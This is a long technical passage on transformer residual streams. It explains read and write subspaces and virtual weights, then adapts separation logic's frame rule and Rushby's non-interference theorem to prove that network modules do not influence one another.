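# Non-interference and frame conditions for neural network modules that share a residual stream

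## What is a residual stream, and why keep the modules that share it apart?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the sequence, it holds a vector called the residual stream, a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. The parts of the network that do the computing take their input from this vector and add their output to it. Because they share this vector, any part can alter a result that another has added, and a mathematical proof about one part may no longer hold once the rest of the network runs. One possible remedy is to give each part its own portion of the stream and prove that the portions do not interfere with each other.

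A transformer first looks up a starting vector, called the embedding, for each token. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward layer (also known as a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). An attention head moves information between positions by computing a weight for each other position and adding a weighted mix of the information there. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into scores for the possible next tokens. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its stream has 768 dimensions. The number of dimensions is the stream's width, written d.

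The residual stream does no processing of its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Because the sum is exact, the vector at any point can be split into contributions from identifiable parts of the network. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) bases its survey of the connections inside whole models on this fact. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream's individual coordinates have no special status, since rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, gives a model that behaves identically. A "portion" of the stream therefore has to mean a subspace (a set of directions) rather than a block of coordinates.

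### Read and write subspaces

Attention heads and feed-forward layers have the same outer form, which Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, set out in a single formula. Written for column vectors, it is

x → x + W g(R x)

and anything that fits it counts here as a module. The reading matrix R picks some numbers out of the stream x, the function g computes something from them, and the writing matrix W turns the answer into a vector that the module adds to the stream. In a feed-forward layer R and W are the two weight matrices and g is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In an attention head R stacks three matrices. Two of them, the query and key matrices, settle where the head attends, and the third, the value matrix, settles what it copies from there. The function g then also draws on R x at other positions. The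 formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling of the stream that most transformers carry out before each reading step and that causes difficulties of its own.

The read subspace of a module is the row space of R, the set of all linear combinations of its rows. If two streams differ only by a vector orthogonal to every row, R x is the same for both, so the module adds the same vector to each. The write subspace is the column space of W. The vector the module adds always lies in this subspace, so the part of the stream orthogonal to it doesn't change.

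These are real restrictions for attention heads. A head in GPT-2 small works with 64 dimensions at a time, so its write subspace has at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions and its read subspace has at most 3 × 64 = 192. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) observes that heads in general have low rank, which confines each one to a small subspace of the stream. Feed-forward layers typically have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and unless something restricts the weights, their rows and columns span the whole stream. The definitions are therefore more informative about single neurons than about the whole layer, since each neuron, as Wang notes, reads along one direction and writes along another.

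A four-dimensional stream is enough to show how a collision happens. Let it start as x = (2, 1, 0, 3), and let g replace negative numbers with zero. Module A has R_A = (1, 1, 0, 0) and the column W_A = (0, 0, 1, 0), so it adds up the first two coordinates and puts the sum in the third. Its read subspace is the line through (1, 1, 0, 0), and its write subspace is the third axis. If the stream had been (0, 3, 0, 50), A would have computed the same 3, because the difference between the two streams, (−2, 2, 0, 47), is at right angles to the only row of R_A. Module C runs later and needs the sum, so it reads the third coordinate with R_C = (0, 0, 1, 0). Module B runs between A and C. It reads the fourth coordinate with R_B = (0, 0, 0, 1) and subtracts it from the third with W_B = (0, 0, −1, 0).

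| Module | Reads | Adds | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (2, 1, 3, 3) |
| B | 3 | (0, 0, −3, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 3) |
| C | 0 | nothing | (2, 1, 0, 3) |

B never reads the third coordinate, but it erases A's result there, so C reads 0 instead of 3. If B's writing matrix is (1, −1, 0, 0) instead, B adds (3, −3, 0, 0), the stream becomes (5, −2, 3, 3), and C reads 3 as intended. This version of B changes both coordinates that A reads, but a second copy of A placed after B would still compute 5 − 2 = 3. Separate modules can therefore share coordinates, as long as the directions they write are orthogonal to the directions that others read.

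### Virtual weights and bandwidth

The same bookkeeping works at any size. Write o_i for the numbers that module i computes, so that it adds W_i o_i to the stream. A later module j then reads

R_j x = R_j x₀ + Σ R_j W_i o_i

where x₀ is the embedding and the sum runs over all earlier modules. Elhage and colleagues call the product R_j W_i a virtual weight, since it acts as a direct connection between two modules, even when many layers lie between them. In the example R_C W_A is 1, which is the connection the design calls for, and R_B W_A is 0. The fault is in R_C W_B, which is −1 with B's first writing matrix and 0 with the second. A virtual weight of zero means that every row of R_j is at right angles to every column of W_i. Nothing that module i adds can then reach module j directly, for any input whatever. For an attention head the product has three parts, one each for queries, keys and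 values, and all three have to vanish.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that a virtual weight covers only the path through the stream from one write to one read, and omits the nonlinear computation inside the modules. If R_C W_A is zero, A cannot affect C directly, but it may still do so through a third module that reads what A writes and writes something C reads. A nonzero virtual weight shows only that an influence is possible, because the two modules may never be active on the same text. Wang makes this distinction for his own survey, which maps the connections that the weights permit rather than their actual use.

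Exact zeros also do not arise by chance. Wang measures each pair by the size of the virtual weight divided by the sizes of R_j and W_i, a number between 0 and 1, and proves that its square averages exactly 1/d for randomly oriented subspaces. In GPT-2 small that is 1/768, a small overlap for any one pair. But counting neurons individually, Wang finds about 630 million candidate connections among the model's 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers.

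Elhage and colleagues treat the residual stream as a communication channel whose dimensions serve as memory or bandwidth. A vector that one module adds persists until another module cancels it. They say individual heads, which operate on 64 or 128 dimensions each, "can very easily write to completely disjoint subspaces and not interact". But at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the preceding feed-forward layers contain about 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and they have to communicate with about as many neurons in later layers. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the stream must carry this information in superposition, that is, along more directions than it has dimensions, with slight overlaps among them.

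Evidence from trained models is mixed on whether modules use separate parts of the residual stream. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that two language models write features into low-rank subspaces that later layers then read, so something like private channels can form in training without anyone designing them. But Friedman and colleagues say circuits are hard to trace partly because different heads may write to the same subspace. Modules may also erase each other's output. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons whose read and write directions were nearly opposite, and suggested that these perform "memory management" by clearing out what earlier layers had left. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) later identified erasure in a four-layer transformer, where several heads in the third layer (layer 2, counting from zero) consistently remove the output of one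 head in the first. Such erasure probably helps the model by freeing room in a crowded stream, but it invalidates any proof that relies on the first head's output still being there.

### What a proof about a network has to cover

To verify a network is to prove that it has a stated property for every input in a stated set. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) divides the work into a formal specification and an algorithm that decides whether the network meets it. The specification can require that small changes to a picture not change its label, or that two loan applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision, but nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog. The annual competition for verification tools uses the same scheme. Each problem pairs a network with a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, and a tool scores by proving the property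 or producing a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Testing a network on a million examples and finding no errors does not prove the property or produce a counterexample.

For a plain layered network, Bollig writes a formula for each layer and joins the formulas through the values that pass between layers. If the functions g are simple and piecewise linear, an algorithm can in principle always decide the combined formula. In practice, size is the obstacle, and transformers add nonlinear operations that are hard for the tools to handle. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers with three heads each, and their designers also replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind to make the task manageable. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification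 as an open problem.

One response is to prove something about a small piece of a large model. To do this at the scale of GPT-2 small, Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, had to remove the normalisation and replace the attention heads in the piece with short symbolic programs. He then verified a circuit with three connections that chooses the right closing quotation mark on 1,280 fixed prompts. A proof needs an exact circuit, although a near-exact one would be enough for most purposes. On the closely related task of choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, smaller circuits came close, but the extracted circuit was exact only when it retained all 144 of the model's heads.

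Engineers who verify large systems usually work with contracts. A contract states what a component may assume about its input and what it then guarantees about its output. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes how to do this for machines that contain learned components. Engineers verify each component separately, then check that its guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the next. The paper adds that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces between components do not preserve the meaning the contracts depend on.

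The residual stream is an interface with this weakness, as the four-dimensional example shows. Module A can have the contract "if the third coordinate is 0 and the first two are not negative, then afterwards the third holds the sum of the first two". (A needs the assumption about the third coordinate because a module can only add to the stream, so any value already there would make the result wrong.) C assumes that the third coordinate holds this sum. B guarantees that it subtracts the fourth coordinate from the third whenever the fourth is positive. All three contracts are true, and A's guarantee matches C's assumption word for word, but the network gives the wrong answer. The contracts lack a statement of what B leaves unchanged. Program verification has long had ways to make and use such statements, chiefly the frame rule of separation logic, and computer security has a related notion,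 non-interference.

Without such a statement, a proof that C receives A's result has to work through the inner computation of every module in between, and it has to be checked again if any of them is retrained. The alternative is to assume the worst about the modules one does not understand, but this can greatly weaken the guarantee, even for tiny models. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proved an average accuracy of 99.92% but took about 2^47 arithmetic operations. A proof that used the known structure of the model needed only about 2^25 operations and still guaranteed 95.3%. Shorter proofs guaranteed about 70%, and the weakest guaranteed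 practically nothing, although the models' actual accuracy was unchanged.

Gross and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to small leftover terms that look like noise. If we don't know how these terms combine across components, the proof has to allow for the worst combination, and that worst case grows quickly with the number of components even when the actual noise is small. A virtual weight of exactly zero removes one such term from the sum. We can then drop B's direct contribution from a proof about C without knowing what B computes, which is the main attraction of keeping modules apart. Modules still have to pass results to one another, so we would want a list of permitted influences, with zeros for all the rest.

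Whether this aim is realistic depends on two questions. Can anyone arrange the read and write subspaces of a working transformer so that the forbidden virtual weights are provably zero, or at least provably small? And since the modules share a limited number of dimensions, how much extra width would the arrangement need, and how much would it reduce performance?

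## What do the frame rule and non-interference guarantee for programs?

In program verification, a contract for a piece of code is usually a Hoare triple, {p} c {q}, where c is a command, p is a condition on the state before c runs, and q is a condition on the state afterwards. For example, {x = 2} x := x + 1 {x = 3} is true. Reynolds, in *Separation Logic* (2002), counts a triple as true if every run of c that starts in a state satisfying p avoids memory errors and, if it ends, ends in a state satisfying q. A stricter kind of triple also requires every run to end.

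The triple about x covers only the variable that the command uses. A larger program has many other variables, and to prove something about it, we need to know that facts about them still hold after the command runs. The rule of constancy lets us infer {p ∧ r} c {q ∧ r} from {p} c {q}, where ∧ means "and", for any condition r that mentions no variable that c modifies. We can therefore add y = 7 to both sides of the example and get {x = 2 ∧ y = 7} x := x + 1 {x = 3 ∧ y = 7}. Reynolds describes the rule as vital for scalability, since we can prove a small triple once and then add the facts we need for the surrounding program. A footnote in *Local Reasoning for Global Invariants, Part II* (2013) notes that the rule is also called the invariance axiom.

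### How aliasing breaks the rule of constancy

The rule fails for programs with pointers. Reynolds divides the program state into a store, which gives each variable a value, and a heap, which gives each memory address in use a value. A variable can hold an address, and [x] is the memory cell at the address x holds. The command [x] := 4 puts 4 into that cell but doesn't modify the variable x, which still holds the same address. The condition x ↦ 3 means that the heap consists of a single cell, at address x, containing 3. The condition x ↦ − means the same, except that the cell may contain any value.

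Take the true triple {x ↦ −} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4} and add the condition y ↦ 3. The command modifies no variables at all, so the rule of constancy gives

{x ↦ − ∧ y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 ∧ y ↦ 3}

Suppose x and y both hold the address 10, and cell 10 contains 3. The precondition is true. After the command, cell 10 contains 4, so y ↦ 3 is false, and so is the triple. The variables x and y are aliases, two names for one cell, and checking which variables a command modifies can't reveal this. With the exact meaning of ↦, the precondition forces x and y to be aliases, because each half describes the entire heap as one cell. If we relax the meaning so that the heap may contain other cells, x and y may differ, and the conclusion is correct exactly when they do.

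One remedy is to state that the pointers lead to different cells, but this soon becomes unwieldy. Reynolds considers a short loop that reverses a linked list in place. Throughout, the program holds two lists, the part still to be reversed and the part already done, and it goes wrong if they share a cell. A proof therefore has to state that no cell is reachable from both. If the program also holds a third list that the loop should not change, the proof has to state that this list shares no cells with either of the others. With n structures, the proof has to rule out sharing between n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

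### The separating conjunction and the frame rule

Separation logic builds the prohibition on sharing into a new connective, the separating conjunction, written ∗. The condition p ∗ q is true of a heap if we can divide the heap into two parts with no cell in common, with p true of one part and q of the other. For example, x ↦ 4 ∗ y ↦ 3 describes a heap of two cells, so x and y must differ. The condition x ↦ 1 ∗ x ↦ 1 is never true, because one cell can't be in both parts. In general p doesn't imply p ∗ p, and p ∗ q doesn't imply p, since each condition accounts for particular cells. For the three lists we can write "list i ∗ list j ∗ list x" and leave out the statements about pairs.

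O'Hearn used this connective to repair the rule of constancy. His frame rule lets us infer {p ∗ r} c {q ∗ r} from {p} c {q}, again provided that c modifies no variable in r. Applied to the pointer example it gives

{x ↦ − ∗ y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 ∗ y ↦ 3}

which is true, because the precondition now excludes the case in which x and y are aliases. The name comes from the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the difficulty of describing a change without listing everything that stays the same.

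O'Hearn calls the variables and cells that a command uses its footprint. A proof can concentrate on these cells alone, which O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang call local reasoning in *Local Reasoning about Shared Mutable Data Structure*. In a passage that Reynolds quotes, "The value of any other cell will automatically remain unchanged". The footprint includes cells that the command only reads, because trying to read a cell that doesn't exist causes a memory error, which makes the triple false. The precondition p therefore has to provide every cell that c reads, writes or frees, except those that c allocates itself. The command c neither reads nor writes the cells that r describes.

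The frame rule is sound because commands in Reynolds's language are local. Suppose a heap consists of two separate parts, h₀ and h₁, and c can't cause a memory error when it runs on h₀ alone. Locality means that c can't cause one on the whole heap either, and that any result on the whole heap is a possible result on h₀ with h₁ added, unchanged. To prove the frame rule, assume {p} c {q} and start with a heap that satisfies p ∗ r. Some part h₀ satisfies p, and the rest, h₁, satisfies r. By the triple, c runs on h₀ without error and any result satisfies q. By locality, c also runs without error on the whole heap and leaves h₁ unchanged. The variables in r haven't changed either, so h₁ still satisfies r and the final heap satisfies q ∗ r.

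Locality depends on the programming language, and adding a single command can break it. Suppose a command set z to 1 if cell 10 is in use and to 0 otherwise. On an empty heap, z would always end up as 0. The frame rule would extend this result to a heap that contains cell 10, where it is false. The rule would also fail if the allocation command always picked the lowest free address, because that address would depend on which cells were already taken. Reynolds's language has no command that tests whether a cell is in use, and its allocation command may pick any unused addresses.

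Yang and O'Hearn (2002) proved in *A Semantic Basis for Local Reasoning* that the frame rule is sound and, in a sense, complete. Reynolds explains that if we know only one triple about a command, the frame rule and three standard rules let us derive every other triple that follows from it.

The frame rule does not help when two structures share cells. Reynolds gives the example of a procedure that copies a binary tree, first the left branch and then the right. A natural contract is that the input still represents the same tree afterwards and that a separate copy now exists. Suppose the left branch is ((3·4)·(5·6)), and the right branch is (5·6) and uses the same cells as the second half of the left. The contract would allow the procedure, while copying the left branch, to swap the cells that hold its two halves. The left branch would still represent ((3·4)·(5·6)), but the right branch would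 now represent (3·4). The actual procedure never does this, but the contract is too weak to prove it. Reynolds's solution is a stronger contract, under which anything true of the heap before the call is still true of the same cells afterwards.

Region logic, a related system by Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, has frame conditions that separately list the regions of memory a command may read, write or allocate. Its frame rule allows the command to read cells that r depends on, whereas in separation logic the command may not touch those cells at all.

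### Non-interference as a comparison of two runs

Computer security has a different concern, which is what one user of a shared machine can find out about another. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, modelled the machine as a set of states, with a function that gives the next state after each user's command and another that gives what each user sees in each state. Let w be a sequence of commands by various users, and let out_u(w) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out all of w from its initial state. A group of users G does not interfere with a group G′ if

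out_u(w) = out_u(w without G's commands)

for every sequence w and every user u in G′. Whatever G does, the users in G′ see exactly what they would have seen if G had done nothing.

This condition catches leaks that a list of file permissions misses. Suppose Bob isn't allowed to open Alice's files, but both save to the same disk. If Alice fills the disk, Bob gets an error message when he tries to save, which he wouldn't get if we deleted her commands. His output depends on what she did, so she interferes with him. The error message on its own is harmless, and we detect the interference only by comparing the two runs.

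A common modern version of non-interference varies the secret data instead of deleting commands. Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier (2026), in *Hyper Separation Logic*, define non-interference as the requirement that any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, whatever their confidential inputs. They class it as a hyperproperty, a property that relates several runs of a program, whereas an ordinary Hoare triple describes each run separately. Von Oheimb, in *Information Flow Control Revisited*, complements non-interference with "nonleakage", which concerns the flow of information during a run rather than whether an observer can detect another party's actions.

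### Rushby's observe and alter sets

Checking the 1982 definition directly would mean examining every possible sequence of commands. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives conditions on single steps instead. He divides the state into named objects, each with a value. Each party u may use the values of objects in a set observe(u) and change the values of objects in a set alter(u). A flow policy specifies which parties may influence which others, and u ⇝ v means that u may influence v. Every party may influence itself.

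The sets have to match what the parties really do, so Rushby makes three assumptions:

1. The output of an action by u depends only on the objects in observe(u).
2. If an action by u changes an object, the new value depends only on the objects in observe(u).
3. An action by u changes no object outside alter(u).

"Depends only" means that if two states agree on every object in observe(u), the same action by u must give the same output in both, and any object the action changes in either state must end up with the same value in both. A party that adds 1 to an object must therefore have that object in its observe set, since the new value depends on the old one. This matters for the residual stream, where every write is an addition. Rushby notes that an influential earlier model, by Bell and La Padula, gave no such definition of "observe" and "alter", and that a system could satisfy its rules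 with the two meanings swapped.

His theorem also requires the policy to contain u ⇝ v whenever some object is in both alter(u) and observe(v). Any system that meets this condition and the three assumptions is secure for the policy.

In the proof, two states look the same to v if they agree on the values of all objects in observe(v). If u may not influence v, no action by u can change an object that v observes, so the state looks the same to v before and after u acts. If u may influence v, and two states look the same to both u and v, they still look the same to v after u acts, since the new values depend only on what u observes. Rushby then extends both facts from single actions to sequences of any length by induction.

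The 1982 definition of "secure" is too strict for policies that let influence pass only through an intermediary. Rushby's standard example is a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a network. A component called Red receives each message and passes its contents to an encryption unit, Crypto, and its address header to another unit, Bypass. Both pass their output to a component called Black, which sends the message out. Red may influence Crypto and Bypass, and these may influence Black, but Red may not influence Black directly. No working device could satisfy this policy under the 1982 definition, because what Black sends depends on what Red received. Adding Red ⇝ Black to the policy would permit Red to pass messages straight to Black unencrypted.

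Rushby adopts a solution by Haigh and Young. Before comparing the two runs, we delete an action only if no chain of permitted influences leads from it, through later actions, to the observer. Rushby illustrates this with four parties and three registers, u, v and x, which all start at 0. Party U sets u to 1, V sets v to 2, W sets x to u + v, and X outputs x. The policy permits U ⇝ W, V ⇝ W and W ⇝ X. In a faulty variant, X outputs u + v directly. The table gives X's output after the full sequence of actions and after the shortened one.

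| Actions before X's output | Actions left after deletion | Correct system (full, shortened) | Faulty system (full, shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, V | none | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| U, W, V | U, W | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
| U, V, W | U, V, W | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The correct system gives the same output in both runs every time. In the faulty system, X can detect actions that W has not passed on. We could also have found the fault from the sets alone. In the correct system, U and W share register u, V and W share v, and W and X share x, all of which the policy permits. In the faulty system, X has to observe u, which U alters, but the policy doesn't contain U ⇝ X.

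Rushby's condition is sufficient for security but not necessary, because a party may have the right to alter an object and never use that right. An overlap between the sets is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that information leaks. The policy also doesn't control what an intermediary passes on. An encryption unit that forwarded every message in plain text would satisfy the policy. Rushby treats specifying what such components must do as a separate problem.

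### Combining the two guarantees

The frame rule limits what a command can change, and non-interference limits what an observer can learn. If a command copies a secret from cell x to a public cell y, the frame rule still guarantees that every cell except y keeps its value, but anyone who can read y now has the secret. Conversely, a command that sets x to 0 satisfies non-interference for an observer who can't see x or anything computed from x, but it destroys the old value of x, so any proof that relied on that value fails.

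The guarantees of the frame rule and non-interference overlap for cells outside a command's footprint. A local command neither reads nor writes these cells, so its result can't depend on their contents. The frame rule doesn't restrict how information moves among the cells inside the footprint, so a flow policy is needed there.

In *The Meaning of Memory Safety*, Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce (2017) derive both a frame rule and a non-interference guarantee from the same set of theorems. They study a small programming language in which a pointer consists of an identifier for a block of memory and a position within that block. Programs can't invent or inspect identifiers, and any access through an invalid pointer stops the program with an error. A program can therefore reach only the blocks it already has pointers to and any it allocates.

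They then ask what happens if we add extra blocks to the memory in which a program starts. One theorem shows that a program that finishes normally still does so. The program leaves the extra blocks unchanged and gives the same result, except that newly allocated blocks may have different identifiers. A second theorem shows that a program that runs forever still does so. A third shows that programs that stop with an error still stop with an error, provided that the original state contains no pointer to the extra blocks. Otherwise, an access that used to fail might succeed.

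Non-interference follows when we compare two runs of a program that differ only in the extra blocks it can't reach. Either both runs continue forever, both stop with an error, or both finish with the same result up to the choice of identifiers. The program can't change the unreachable blocks or find out whether they exist.

The same theorems give a variant of the frame rule. O'Hearn's rule works even for unsafe languages such as C, but someone has to verify that each memory access stays within the footprint. The variant needs no such check and holds even for faulty or malicious code, because the language prevents the program from accessing blocks it can't reach. However, it requires a stricter separation. The program must have no way of reaching the other blocks, not merely avoid accessing them. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues give the example of an image decoder written in Java. If the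 decoder has no way to reach a window object elsewhere in the program, it can't affect the window, even if we know little about what the decoder computes.

Some languages relax these protections for practical reasons. Some relaxations weaken the guarantee of secrecy but keep the guarantee that a program can't modify memory it can't reach. Others make any reasoning from reachability invalid.

Hyper Separation Logic extends the frame rule to properties of several runs. Gospodinov and colleagues replace the conditions p and q with conditions on sets of states, so a triple can express, for example, that any two runs with the same input have the same output. They also define a new conjunction, ⋆. A set of states satisfies P ⋆ F if there are two sets, one satisfying P and one satisfying F, such that every state in the original set splits into a state from each, with no heap cell in common. Their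 frame rule turns a triple with precondition P and postcondition Q into one with precondition P ⋆ F and postcondition Q ⋆ F.

In one example, a program derives two values from a public input and stores them in cells x and y. It then calls a function that uses x and a secret, and finally adds the function's result to the value in y. The function's contract doesn't mention y, but by the frame rule, y still has the same value in both runs after the call. The proof needs this fact for the final sum.

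Among the rule's other side conditions, F may not assert that some run exists, because the command might never finish and that run would have no final state. The program in the example also makes random choices, so two runs with identical inputs can differ in their outputs. Gospodinov and colleagues therefore prove a weaker property for it, generalised non-interference. For any two runs with the same public inputs, there must be a third that shares these inputs and has the secret inputs of the first and the public outputs of the second. They say no earlier separation logic could express this property. They checked the soundness of their logic with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

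All these results rely on a state made up of distinct cells or named objects, where two parts are separate if they share none. But the frame rule doesn't require memory addresses. *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic*, by Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang, replaces the heap with any separation algebra, a kind of structure that lets one combine separate pieces of state, and defines what it means for an operation to act locally on it. To apply the rule to a vector whose coordinates have no special status, we would first have to define its separate pieces.

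## What would the two guarantees require of a residual stream?

Each module's weights determine which directions of the residual stream it can read and write. The stream isn't divided into cells as a heap is, but conditions on these directions are enough to carry over both the frame rule and non-interference.

Two searches of the preprint literature found no published frame rule or non-interference theorem for residual streams, so the derivation below is this reference's own, although an earlier one may exist. It needs only elementary linear algebra and Rushby's theorem, and it ignores normalisation. The closest published work is a transformer design by Friedman and colleagues, in which each module reads a fixed set of variables and writes its result to a dedicated subspace, orthogonal to the others. They trained transformers with this design so that the trained model would be easy to translate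 into a program.

### The frame condition

A module changes the stream from x to x′ = x + W g(R x). Take any matrix P whose rows are all orthogonal to the module's write subspace, so that P W = 0. Then

P x′ = P x + P W g(R x) = P x

P x stays the same whatever g computes. So if a statement r depends on the stream only through P x and is true before the module runs, it is still true afterwards. From a triple {p} module {q} we can therefore infer {p ∧ r} module {q ∧ r}. This is the rule of constancy, with the condition "r depends only on P x, and P W = 0" in place of "r mentions no variable that the command modifies".

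In the four-dimensional example from the first section, module A guarantees that the third coordinate holds the sum of the first two, and module B runs next. In its harmless version, B writes along (1, −1, 0, 0). The rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) are both orthogonal to that direction, so B can't change the sum of the first two coordinates or the third coordinate. A's guarantee depends only on these two numbers, so it still holds after B runs. The statement "the first coordinate is 2" doesn't, because B changes that coordinate. In its harmful version, B writes along (0, 0, −1, 0), which changes the third coordinate, so we can't use the rule to conclude that A's guarantee still holds.

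We can't relax the condition without knowing more about g. If u is a row with u W ≠ 0, some output of g would change the value of u x, and we would have to analyze g to know whether it ever produces such an output.

Many modules also add a constant vector, the bias. Elhage and colleagues point out that we can do without biases by giving the stream a dimension that always holds 1. In the formula used here, we can let one output of g always equal 1 and put the bias in the matching column of W. The bias then belongs to the write subspace, which is correct because it shifts the stream. But it's the same in every run, so it carries no information about the text.

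### Direct and indirect influence

Direct non-interference from module i to a later module j means the virtual weight R_j W_i is zero. This is the frame condition with P = R_j, since module i then leaves every number j reads unchanged.

One module can still influence another indirectly, through a third. In the example, let module D read the third coordinate, where A puts its sum, and add it to the fourth. Let module E read only the fourth. The virtual weight from A to E is zero. But if A writes 3, D raises the fourth coordinate from 3 to 6, and E reads 6. Without A, E would read 3.

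We can track such chains with a graph that has an arrow from module i to module k whenever i runs in an earlier layer or sublayer than k and R_k W_i ≠ 0. Heads in the same attention layer all read the stream before any of them writes, so there are no arrows between them. If the graph has no path from i to j, j's output can't depend on what i computes.

The proof compares two runs on the same text. In the second run, we replace g_i with any other function, or with zero, which amounts to deleting module i. We leave every other module alone. The claim is that every module k other than i gives the same output in both runs if no path leads to it from i. Assume that this is true of all modules that run before k. Module k reads

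R_k x = R_k x₀ + Σ R_k W_m o_m

where the sum runs over the earlier modules m. The embedding x₀ is the same in both runs. If R_k W_m = 0, the term for m vanishes. If R_k W_m ≠ 0, there is an arrow from m to k. Then m can't be i, and no path can lead from i to m, because either would give a path from i to k. By assumption, o_m is then the same in both runs. So every term in the sum is the same, k reads the same numbers, and its output is the same. By induction over the layers, the claim is true of every module, including j.

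By the same argument, we can delete every module that has no path to j without changing j's output, so a proof about j has to cover only the modules with a path to it. If every path from i to j goes through m, then holding m's output fixed leaves no path from i to j, so i can influence j only through m. This corresponds to Rushby's encryption device, where messages may reach Black only through Crypto and Bypass.

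The embedding is the first writer in the graph, and the unembedding is the last reader. A module with no path to the unembedding can't affect the predicted token.

A path in the graph does not establish influence. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* cites a finding about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many virtual weights between features, the units of meaning researchers extract from a model's activity, went unused over millions of tokens because the two features each one connected were never active together.

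The graph can also contain a path that a finer division would remove. Suppose module i affects only what the first neuron of a feed-forward layer reads, and module j reads only what the second neuron writes. If we treat the layer as one module, there is a path from i to j. But g acts on each neuron separately, so we may treat each neuron as a module, and the path disappears. Rushby applies the same reasoning to a case where A may influence B and B may influence C, but A may not influence C at all. Under the 1982 definition, this makes sense only if B consists of two isolated parts, and he says it's then more natural to count them as two components.

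In an ordinary trained model, the graph may be too dense for the path argument to prove much. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) applies a similar test to find which parts of a language model's internal state are "causally disconnected" from its output. In the stream after layer 8, every direction failed the test because at least one later module could read it. The query matrices of the later heads alone, taken together, read the entire stream. Anything a module has written to the stream by that point therefore has an arrow to some later module.

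### All token positions at once

A single test is enough for all pairs of positions, even though attention heads move information between them.

Write the streams side by side as the columns of a matrix X. An attention head with value matrix W_V and writing matrix W_O adds W_O W_V X Aᵀ to X. Here A is the table of attention weights, which gives how much each position takes from each other position, and the raised T means that we swap its rows and columns. Elhage and colleagues describe the split in this expression. A mixes the positions, while W_O W_V acts on the vector at each position independently. A later module j reads

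R_j W_O W_V X Aᵀ

from this addition. If R_j W_O = 0, the whole product is zero at every position, whatever the head attends to. The frame condition works in the same way, since P W_O = 0 protects P x at every position. In the induction proof we only have to let o_m stand for the outputs of module m at all positions together. The number of tests therefore depends on the number of modules and not on the length of the text.

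Since the same weights apply at every position, the test can't be used to set different permissions for different parts of the text. For example, it can't prove that a confidential paragraph has no effect on the answer to a later question. Language models usually mask each position's attention to later ones, but the softmax function that produces the attention weights gives every unmasked position a weight above zero.

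### Rushby's conditions for vectors

To apply Rushby's theorem, we can treat every direction u as the name of an object with value u x. Then observe(j) is the read subspace of module j, and alter(i) contains every direction u with u W_i ≠ 0. These sets overlap exactly when some combination of the rows of R_j is not orthogonal to W_i, which means R_j W_i ≠ 0. The theorem requires the policy to permit i ⇝ j whenever the sets overlap, so the virtual weight R_j W_i must be zero whenever the policy forbids i ⇝ j.

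We still have to check his three assumptions about what the parties do. A module's output depends only on R x, and the module changes no direction outside its alter set, so two of the assumptions hold. The other one fails. It requires the new value of a changed object to depend only on what the party observes, but the new value here is

u x + u W g(R x)

and this includes the old value u x, which the module may have no way to read. We could add all the altered directions to the observe set. But then any two modules that add to the same direction would count as interfering, even if neither of them reads it.

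It is enough to make the weaker assumption that the change a party makes to an object depends only on what the party observes. Rushby's proof uses the original assumption in one step, where two states look the same to both u and v, and he has to show that they still look the same to v after u acts. Under the weaker assumption, any object that v observes starts with the same value in both states, and u adds the same amount to it in both, so the values remain equal. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

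This works only for the version of the theorem that handles intermediaries. Rushby's version for the 1982 definition also requires v to observe everything that u observes whenever u may influence v. In a transformer, a module that reads one head's result would also have to read everything that the head reads, and the same would hold for whatever reads that module's result.

### What "disjoint" has to mean

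Elhage and colleagues' remark that heads can write to "completely disjoint subspaces" has more than one meaning. In a two-dimensional stream, suppose three modules write along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any two of these lines meet only at zero, so one might call them disjoint. If the modules write the amounts a, b and c, the stream holds

a (1, 0) + b (0, 1) + c (1, 1) = (a + c, b + c)

The stream is (1, 1) both when a and b are 1 and c is 0, and when a and b are 0 and c is 1, so no reader can distinguish the two cases. This happens because c's direction, (1, 1), is the sum of the other two directions, which means the three subspaces are not independent.

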